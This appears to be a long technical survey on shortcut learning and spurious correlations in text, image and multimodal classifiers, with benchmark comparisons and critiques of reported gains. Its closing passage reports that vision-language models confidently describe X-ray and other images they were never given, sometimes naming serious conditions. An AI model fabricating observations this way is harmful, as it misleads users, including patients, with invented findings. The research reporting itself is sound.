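Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Words such as "romantic" and "horror", which were each associated with one label in the original reviews, therefore tended to stay in place and appear with both labels. An edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, and the whole study cost $10,778.

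The table gives accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear: original test | Linear: edited test | BERT: original test | BERT: edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

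The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same amount of data. Including edited reviews lowered these two classifiers' accuracy on the original test by one to two points, but raised it for three others in the study. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, the mixed data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, was 85.1% with the mixed data and 80.0% with original reviews alone.

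The study's other task is closer to multimodal classification, because the label depends on two inputs. The classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers edited one sentence and left the other unchanged, so the same second sentence appeared with different labels. A network that received only the second sentence scored 60.2% on the ordinary test after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of mostly edited pairs. BERT, which received both sentences, improved from 55.4% to 67.1% on edited pairs and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on original ones.

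*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) later tested the same kind of sentence pairs and found that edited pairs improved generalisation, but no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs did. The edited pairs could also make models less robust to challenge examples. If an edit takes as long as writing a new pair, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

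Edits can leave traces too. BERT could tell an edited film review from an original 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that recognises the edits could ignore a shortcut in edited reviews and keep using it in all others. The gains on unedited Amazon and Yelp reviews suggest that this was not the main outcome.

### Synthetic samples for images with text

Editing photographs by hand is slow, so Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, generated samples by masking. For a question about the colour of a man's tie, the method works as follows:

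1. Find the objects in the image whose names are close in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Compute how much each object contributes to the network's score for the correct answer, and mask the most influential ones, here the tie.
3. Show the network only those influential objects, and strike its top predictions from the list of correct answers. If the answer was "green", the masked image gets the label "not green".
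4. Train on the original and the masked sample.

A companion procedure instead masks an important word in the question. Both procedures leave the opening of the question unchanged, but its usual answer no longer applies, so the opening predicts the answer less reliably.

The samples raised the plain UpDown network's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.7% to 41.2%, but they raised the accuracy of LMH, a version of Learned-Mixin, from 52.5% to 59.0%. LMH's largest gain was on yes/no questions, at almost 15 points, while "other" questions gained less than three. On VQA v2, the samples lowered LMH's overall accuracy from 61.6% to 59.9%, and its yes/no accuracy by almost five points. Inverted guessing would produce a similar pattern, so the overall gain on VQA-CP v2 is weak evidence that the network had learned to look at the tie.

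*Beyond Spurious Signals* uses counterfactual samples to train large vision-language models that classify sarcasm and sentiment. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often with the sarcastic label. The method masks the words or image regions that carry the meaning and trains the model to give the remaining context the wrong label.

In the worked example, this would make the word predict the correct label for 85% of full posts and 15% of context-only copies, so it would be uninformative to a simple classifier. But because the copies are visibly incomplete, a large network could learn to predict the label the word indicates in full posts and the opposite label in the copies.

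The full method trains three experts, one on ordinary data, one with added image counterfactuals and one with added text counterfactuals. A trained classifier, called the router, chooses which experts to combine for each input. With the Qwen2-VL model, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.4% on the cleaned sarcasm dataset MMSD2.0 and from 69.8% to 72.1% on a sentiment dataset. Training a single model on the counterfactuals, without experts or a router, already gave 88.1% on sarcasm.

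The router was the weak part. Of 569 test tweets that needed a debiasing expert, it sent only 57 to the right combination, and it treated most of the others as ordinary. Both tests are also in-distribution, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the method works when a shortcut fails.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for images that does not require anyone to name the cue. The method searches for the regions of a picture whose removal pushes the prediction towards a competing class, for example from goose to coot. It fills these regions with blurred or averaged colours, keeps the label "goose", and trains the model on the result. With a CLIP encoder, the paper reports gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renderings.

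This masking removes whatever the network relies on most, whether that is the water behind the goose or the goose's head. It therefore teaches the network to use more of the available evidence rather than to ignore a shortcut. The higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is consistent with this, since giving up a useful shortcut would tend to lower accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Balanced data can correct a classifier even if the rest of the network never trains on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

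1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small held-out set and balance it, so that every combination of label and surface cue is equally common. This means keeping the whole of the smallest group and sampling equally many examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Do this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

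The table gives accuracy in per cent on two image datasets and two text datasets. The surface cues are the background for Waterbirds, gender for CelebA, negation words for MultiNLI, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women for CivilComments.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: retrained | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
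| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining did about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy fell by up to five points.

Since the encoder stays frozen, retraining can succeed only if the encoder already represents the stable feature. In the worked example, retraining could help a network that detects both cues but gives the word too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that a network can represent the stable feature and still rely on the shortcut. They trained one on bird photographs in which the background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test, but 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network started from pretrained weights, which may have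 supplied some of the features.

They also repeated Shah and colleagues' test, which stacks a simple digit on a harder picture, this time without pretraining. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the harder feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a photograph of a car or truck, the original training data also had to include some mismatched images, but 1% was enough.

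The benefit of last-layer retraining comes mostly from the balance of the held-out data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both the training set and the held-out set, and compared retraining with ERM on the two sets combined. Retraining tended to help only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They explain the success of a variant without group labels in the same way. It gives more weight to examples that the first network misclassifies, which come disproportionately from the small groups.

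Retraining only the last layer cannot separate features that the encoder has merged. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this method on skin images in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*). Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the units that the new layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

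An encoder may also lose the stable feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain on selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs with four artificial shortcuts. Retraining only its last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network on bird photographs, the figures were 95.7% and 98.2%.

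These tests use images or text alone. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) applies a related idea to CLIP, but it still classifies single images. It infers each image's surface cue from text descriptions, keeps the image features fixed, and trains only the text prompt with a reweighted loss.

In an image-text classifier with separate frozen encoders, a new linear last layer could reduce reliance on the telltale word, but it could not represent how the image and caption relate to each other.

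### When the edits cover only some shortcuts

Real data contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make a classifier worse on some examples. Suppose posts in the worked example also carry a watermark that points to the correct label 80% of the time in training, which gives it log-odds of 1.39. The table shows the total score for the correct label on posts where the stable cue points to that label. A negative score means the classifier misclassifies the post.

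| Misleading cue | No edits | Word randomised | Word and watermark randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.75 | 2.48 | 1.10 |
| Watermark only | 1.45 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Both | −2.02 | −0.29 | 1.10 |

Randomising the word makes the classifier fail on posts where only the watermark misleads. The watermark's weight is unchanged, but the word no longer helps to outweigh it. Alavi proves that in this linear model the lowest score always improves as edits cover more shortcuts, even while individual groups get worse. Edits need not cover every shortcut if the stable cue outweighs the remaining ones combined. A watermark that was right only 70% of the time would have log-odds of 0.85, and randomising the word would be enough.

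Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the other four were misleading.

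Faulty edits are most harmful when coverage is partial. An automatic editor may change the content by mistake while the old label stays, which makes the stable cue look less reliable. With the 70% watermark left in place, the stable cue is no more accurate than the watermark once 10% of the edits reverse it, because it is then right only 70% of the time in training. In the bird photographs, with only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were faulty. However, *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), which tests synthetic image-caption pairs as training data for matching images to captions, found similar performance with and without the wrongly labelled pairs.

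Alavi also tried to find the shortcuts automatically. The method compares captions of images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with captions of images it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters", and the method keeps a hypothesis if the edit that tests it changes the network's score more than a placebo edit. With exact edits from a prepared library, the method reached 98.0% worst-group accuracy on the photographs with two shortcuts. With edits from an image generator it reached only 78.9%, and on CelebA it did no better than ERM. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

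## Multimodal methods compared under one protocol

Most multimodal results described so far come from the people who proposed the method, each using their own encoders, data splits and tuning. DomainBed compared methods for images under a common protocol and found no clear advantage over ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* makes the same kind of comparison for multimodal inputs. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight methods for multimodal domain generalisation, which means training on some environments and testing on an unseen one.

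### Nine methods and six datasets

The datasets cover three tasks:

- Action recognition uses EPIC-Kitchens, with eight actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC, with seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Both offer video, sound and optical flow.
- Fault diagnosis uses vibration and sound recordings of a motor running at four speeds (HUST Motor). The classifier has to recognise six conditions, such as a bearing fault.
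- Sentiment analysis uses MOSI and MOSEI, which are in English, and CH-SIMS, which is in Chinese. Each dataset counts as one environment.

Every method used the same encoders, splits and optimiser. For each method and dataset, the team tried the default settings and ten random ones, selected one version using held-out data from the training environments, and retrained it with two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks to cover 95 combinations of training environments, test environment and modalities. They also trained a reference model on the target environment itself.

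Four of the methods are closest to the ones discussed in earlier sections:

- JAT applies adversarial alignment both to each modality's features and to the fused features.
- SimMMDG, from Dong, Nejjar and colleagues (2023), in *SimMMDG*, splits each modality's features into a part it shares with the other modalities and a part specific to it. One loss pulls together the shared parts of examples with the same label, another keeps shared and specific parts apart, and an extra module translates one modality's features into another's.
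- MOOSA adds two training tasks that need no labels. The network translates partly masked features from one modality to another, and solves jigsaw puzzles made from several modalities.
- GMP computes one gradient for classification and another for adversarial alignment, rescales both for each modality, and uses projection to reduce conflicts between them. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, point out that earlier balancing methods judge a modality by its accuracy on the training environments, where a modality that generalises poorly may still do well.

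None of the four methods is designed to identify causal features. Adversarial alignment would keep the telltale word in the worked example. SimMMDG sorts features by whether modalities share them, and a shared feature can still be a surface cue.

### How much the methods add to ERM

The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on several environments. The action recognition rows use video and sound.

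| Task | ERM | Average of the eight other methods | Best method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 64.31 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 75.22 |
| Actions, HAC | 68.93 | 69.56 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 92.81 |
| Actions, EPIC-Kitchens | 59.78 | 62.75 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 71.05 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 73.16 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 99.87 |

The paper calls the gains over ERM "marginal". That is fair for sentiment, where the best method gains one point and the average method loses one, and for HAC, where the two-point gain is about as large as the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 1.6 points for ERM and 1.3 for MOOSA). It understates the result on motor faults, where MOOSA gains more than eight points and closes over a quarter of the gap between ERM and the model trained on the target. On EPIC-Kitchens that gap is much smaller, and the best method closes almost half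 of it.

However, achieving the results in the "best method" column requires picking the right method in advance, and the rankings change too much across datasets for that. MBCD, which combines modality dropout with a slowly updated teacher network, leads on EPIC-Kitchens but comes last on motor faults, below ERM. GMP, for which Li and colleagues report state-of-the-art results, is second on motor faults but sixth on EPIC-Kitchens, and it falls below ERM on HAC and sentiment. Picking one of the eight methods at random would gain, on average, about three points over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens and motor faults, and almost nothing on HAC and sentiment.

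MOOSA looks like the exception only in the original tests, where it ranked first in three rows and second in the fourth. When the team repeated the action recognition tests with transformer encoders for five of the methods, MOOSA scored about a point below ERM on both datasets. The largest gain of any method over ERM shrank to 0.7 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.5 on HAC.

JAT is the benchmark method closest to the invariance objectives described earlier. It beats ERM in all four rows, by 0.5 points on sentiment, 0.8 on HAC, 1.0 on motor faults and 3.2 on EPIC-Kitchens. The gain on EPIC-Kitchens disappears with transformer encoders.

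The benchmark's first two authors also led the work on SimMMDG, MOOSA, JAT and GMP, so this is not a fully independent test. But they had little to gain from concluding that such methods improve only marginally on ERM.

On each dataset, training ERM on all the available source environments instead of one raised average accuracy more than switching to the best specialised method did. ERM's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.8% on EPIC-Kitchens, from 61.5% to 68.9% on HAC, and from 42.6% to 69.9% on motor faults. The extra environments also added training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

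### Noise, missing inputs and confidence

The team also tested the HAC classifiers on damaged inputs. Adding wind noise to the audio lowered scores by at most about four points, while blurring the video lowered them by between 8 and 13. SimMMDG fell from second place on clean data to seventh on blurred video, and JAT did worse than ERM.

The classifiers relied much more on video than on sound. Average accuracy on HAC fell by 0.3 to 3.2 points when sound was removed and by 37 to 44 points when video was removed. A much stronger sound encoder, trained on sound alone, reached only 28.5%, compared with 66.8% for video alone, so a weak sound encoder is not the main reason for the gap. When the test clips showed humans, removing the sound raised ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.9%. The sound may have carried cues that held only for animals and cartoons, or just added noise.

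Modality dropout modestly raised ERM's accuracy on sound alone, from 28.5% to 32.7%, and left its accuracy with both modalities almost unchanged.

The dominant modality depends on the task. For motor faults it is vibration, and random noise in the signals reduced every method's accuracy to between 17% and 28%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six conditions. For classifiers trained on MOSI and tested on CH-SIMS, removing the text improved accuracy for eight of the nine methods and did not reduce it for the ninth. This is consistent with CLUE's assumption that text is the misleading modality, but the speech also changed from English to Chinese, which can make a text branch useless whether or not it learned a shortcut.

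A classifier that makes more errors after a shift would do less damage if its confidence fell as well. On HAC, the team measured how often a correct prediction received higher confidence than a wrong one. SimMMDG did best, at 82.6%, against 81.2% for ERM. On motor faults SimMMDG was the worst of the nine, at 60.2%, and MBCD, the least accurate method in the table's motor task, was the best at 84.6%. (The motor test used a single training speed, where MBCD was also the most accurate.)

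The team also tested whether the classifiers could distinguish unfamiliar content from the actions they had learned, by mixing clips from EPIC-Kitchens into the HAC test data. With cartoons as the target environment, all nine classifiers did worse than chance. They tended to rate the kitchen clips as more familiar than the cartoons.

### A second benchmark with the same name

In *MMDG-Bench*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about domain generalisation. They built ten classifiers by combining five training methods (ERM alone and ERM with each of four additions) with two orders of training. One order aligns environments within each modality before fusion, and the other aligns them after. All ten classifiers also use four multimodal components, including Gradient-Blending and translation between modalities.

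With convolutional encoders and three modalities, Zhan and colleagues' best combination scored 72.1% on HAC and 67.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, compared with 66.8% and 64.8% for the best of the earlier methods they reran. Most of this improvement came from parts of the system other than the domain generalisation techniques, which Zhan and colleagues take to be the key. Plain ERM, with the same multimodal components and order of training, scored 71.8% and 66.3%, so the techniques added less than one point on each dataset.

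The results include two larger gains. On EPIC-Kitchens with transformer encoders, two of the techniques raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.1%. In face anti-spoofing, where a classifier uses colour, depth and infrared images to tell a real face from a fake one, matching the feature distributions of the training environments after fusion cut the average error rate from 19.1% to 14.4%. Matching them before fusion raised the error rate from 18.7% to 22.5%.

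Zhan and colleagues attribute such differences to how stable the relation between modalities is. They measured how similarly the classes line up across modalities in each environment. This pattern was fairly constant between kitchens, where aligning first worked better, and less constant between humans, animals and cartoons, where fusing first worked better. The explanation is plausible but rests on three sets of environments. Zhan and colleagues also seem to have tuned the strength of each technique on EPIC-Kitchens using accuracy in the held-out kitchens, which the other benchmark does not allow.

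The two benchmarks give different scores even for the same method. SimMMDG, using video, sound and optical flow on EPIC-Kitchens, scores 68.1% in one and 64.8% in the other. JAT scores 69.9% and 66.8% on HAC. These differences of about three points between protocols are as large as most of the gains that papers report for new methods.

### Natural shifts and constructed shortcuts

Neither benchmark can show whether a method removes shortcuts, because many things change together in a natural shift. Two kitchens differ in layout, lighting, objects and the person wearing the camera. Nobody has recorded which surface cues went with which action, so a method that ignores a misleading cue and a method that copes better with dim light can get the same score. On HAC, for instance, all nine methods in the first benchmark recognised "drinking" in 43% to 58% of human clips but in 3% to 25% of cartoon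 clips. The team suspects that the methods confused drinking with eating, but a shortcut could produce the same pattern.

The gap between a method and the model trained on the target doesn't measure shortcut learning either. In the worked example, the telltale word is right 10% of the time after the shift. A classifier trained on the shifted posts would learn to predict the opposite label from the word and score 90%, while the best classifier that uses only the stable cue scores 75%. No method that relies on stable cues alone can close this 15-point gap, and part of the 22-point gap on HAC may have the same cause.

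In a constructed shift, such as VQA-CP or the shifted MOSI data, the researcher chooses a cue and changes its link to the label, so the cause of a failure is much clearer. But the researcher also chooses the direction and size of the change, which can determine which method performs best. The table shows how much these choices matter in the simulated patients that Zhu and colleagues used to test DISCERN. It gives the AUROC for recovering a hidden disease state when the classifier receives the true underlying variables, under four versions of the link between enrolment and disease.

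| Link at test | Without the subtraction | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.839 | 0.884 |
| Absent | 0.771 | 0.880 |
| Reversed | 0.043 | 0.883 |
| Stronger | 0.995 | 0.880 |

The subtraction would seem indispensable if only the reversed link were tested, and harmful if only the stronger link were tested. Even under reversal, it barely improved predictions of the outcome that a hospital would record, with an AUROC of 0.780 compared with 0.779 for matched ERM. The difference was small because that outcome also depended on other aspects of the patients' physiology, which both classifiers could use.

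### No neutral test of the causal methods

Both benchmarks leave out IRM, counterfactual subtraction (used in CLUE) and causal separation (used in Mai and Han's CmIR). No independent group appears to have published a comparison that tunes these methods and ERM equally on the same multimodal data, but three studies come closest.

*Towards Modality Generalization* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) includes IRM and ERM in a benchmark called ModalBed, with equal tuning and the three selection rules from DomainBed. However, it treats each modality as an environment, so a classifier might train on video and sound and then have to label text. Methods for domain generalisation beat multimodal ones on average when a pretrained model had already mapped all modalities into a common space, but lost this advantage when the new modality had a separately trained encoder. The benchmark tests transfer to a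 new kind of input and could leave a shortcut in the caption undetected.

Zhu and colleagues ran several invariance methods as baselines for DISCERN, and none clearly improved on ERM. For hospital deaths, risk extrapolation had an AUROC of 0.804 in one direction and 0.778 in the other, and group DRO had 0.810 and 0.778, compared with 0.808 and 0.783 for early-fusion ERM. In the Alzheimer's test, risk extrapolation and group DRO both scored 0.736 and an IRM-style method scored 0.728, compared with 0.738 for ERM. However, the paper tested these methods as competitors to its own, and in the Alzheimer's test they ran with fixed settings instead of tuned ones. That test also used age groups as environments and had only 217 target patients.

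The third study, *Beyond Invariance* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compares its own method, FaShift, with others on the shifted MOSI and MOSEI data that Sun and colleagues built for CLUE. FaShift splits the fused features into six factors and treats each speaker as an environment. It replaces one factor at a time with values from similar clips by another speaker and measures how much the prediction changes. It then drops factors with little effect, keeps those with a steady effect, and gives less weight to those whose effect varies between speakers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish causal effects.

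FaShift scores 81.2% on the shifted MOSI data, which the FaShift paper presents as an improvement on the strongest competitor with reported results. Its results table has no out-of-distribution score for CmIR, but Mai and Han report 84.4% for CmIR on shifted MOSI data from the same source. The FaShift and CmIR scores are not directly comparable, because Self-MM scores 76.7% in one paper and 78.1% in the other.

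## Shortcuts in large pretrained vision-language models

The methods in both MMDG benchmarks train on a few environments, whereas large vision-language models start from very large collections of captioned images. That breadth might make special training unnecessary, because web data could supply counterexamples for many surface cues at once, as posts from the shifted environment did for the telltale word in the worked example. However, relying on a cue that rarely misleads on the web would still help the model during training.

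### How CLIP classifies an image

Because CLIP gives matching images and captions similar vectors, it can classify images without any further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone writes a label text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of each text. If $s(x,T_y)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the text for class $y$, the probability of that class is

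$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,T_y)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(x,T_{y'})/\gamma}}$$

The temperature $\gamma$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose $\gamma=0.01$ and a photograph shows a waterbird on land. The bird's shape favours "waterbird" by 0.01 in similarity, and the background favours "landbird" by 0.02, so CLIP gives "landbird" a probability of 73%. The formula adds up all the evidence in the picture, whether it comes from the bird or the background.

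CLIP became known for losing much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier image classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this mainly to the choice of training data, and rules out the size of the training set, the use of language and the contrastive loss as main causes. Replacing captioned ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. If the paper is right, CLIP should be robust where its training data are varied, but still vulnerable to any spurious correlation that is consistent in those data.

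Part of the robustness may also come from overlap between the pretraining data and the tests. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, a standard test set of sketches, paintings and other images. They trained it to confuse DomainNet pictures with random noise, while training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the ordinary training alone. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%. The resulting model is only a rough substitute for one that has never seen a sketch, because learning to treat sketches as noise may do more damage than never seeing them.

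### Reversed backgrounds

CLIP uses the background when classifying birds in the Waterbirds dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The paper's own model, trained on 12 million image-text pairs compared with CLIP's 400 million, was less sensitive to the background.

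In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that most tests of this kind target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to test CLIP's own weaknesses. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal. A polar bear on grass, for example, is in the uncommon group.

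CLIP models with different encoders and pretraining data all did worse on the uncommon group, while the backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that CLIP's objective provides no extra robustness, although larger models and better data did help. Because the test was designed to challenge CLIP, it may overstate the robustness of ImageNet models.

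The drop on CounterAnimal also overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the test with the animal isolated from its surroundings, and for two of the CLIP models the gap between the groups stayed at about 10% and 6%, almost the same as before. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may also be further away or partly turned away from the camera.

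*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual correlations, but much worse when a label was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing. Both weaknesses come from CLIP's link with language, which an ordinary image classifier does not have. Larger versions of CLIP did better.

### SpuriVerse

Newer vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model and can answer free questions about a picture. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in such models by starting from the errors of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o:

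1. Give GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and keep the 11,225 that it answers incorrectly.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation could explain, and have people check its suggestions. GPT-4o proposed 1,717 cases and the people accepted 194.
3. For each case, write two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without. If the question is about the weather and the cue is an umbrella, both scenes are sunny but only one contains an umbrella.
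4. Generate ten images from each description.
5. Test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets of images. Keep the case if at least one model scores at least 30 points lower when the cue is present.

This left 124 cases, which Yang and colleagues count as 124 types of spurious correlation. Each case has its original image and the ten generated images with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

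The last step is valuable because it changes the suspected cue and keeps the answer the same. But with ten images in each set, a 30-point gap is a difference of only three images. A model that is right half the time on both sets would show such a gap by luck in about 13% of cases, and a case qualifies if any of the three models shows it. Some of the types are not correlations in the usual sense, such as the one for objects that simply look alike, like a mannequin and a person.

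Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions. The abstract gives the best accuracy as 37.1%, by Qwen-VL-Max, but two open models scored 37.9% in the full results. Random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Step 1 kept only questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which lowers the scores on the original questions. GPT-4o got 15.3% of them right, compared with 47.0% on the generated images, where it ranked third of the 15 models. The selection also lowers other models' scores to the extent that they make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. The generated images give a fairer estimate, although step 5 selected those cases by the errors of three models. Accuracy on them ranged from 23% to 51%, still far below accuracy on ordinary questions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe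 current systems.

### Training on misleading examples

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o in the prompt to look out for spurious features, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. They trained two open models on some of the types and tested them on others, using about 25 original questions per test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

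| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: unseen types | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: unseen types | Llama: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated images with the cue | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

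Qwen's accuracy more than doubled, to 78.4%, on types of correlation absent from its training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene.

A model could achieve much of the same gain by learning a simpler rule, which is to reject the most obvious answer. This rule would help in SpuriVerse because the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong. Teney and colleagues similarly raised a network's score on VQA-CP by discarding its top answer. The 14-point loss on ordinary questions fits this explanation, because the most obvious answer to those questions is usually right. Yang and colleagues interpret the loss as evidence that the models depend on shortcuts for their normal performance. A test that included pictures in which the cue suggests the correct answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, could help distinguish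 the two explanations.

### Questions that need no image

A model can also ignore the picture and still do well on a benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may know the answer from pretraining, as when a question asks for the height of a refrigerator, or it may learn regularities in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, the answer to more than half the counting questions is "2".

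Testing a model without images reveals what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's regularities. Brown and colleagues therefore train a text-only model on the test questions themselves:

1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions and answers in four parts, without any images.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.

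A question with a high score is probably answerable without the image. Subtracting the model's score before fine-tuning shows how much it learned from the benchmark. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use questions generated from templates. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the score fell by 0.7 points. But GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so its success on those questions seems to come mostly from general knowledge.

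Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters aimed at these regularities. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The advantage from seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points.

Newer models also do well without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

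| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8 | 41.0 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| MMVU | 19.8 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40% to 60% of the questions can be answered from text alone. That range includes lucky guesses, though the scores are still well above chance. GPT-5 scored 48.2% on VideoMME, but it could have reached that score by answering only 31% of the questions from the text and guessing among four options on the rest.

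### Images that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models often describe images they have not been given. They asked 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini's descriptions of nonexistent medical images often included serious conditions, such as heart attacks and melanoma.

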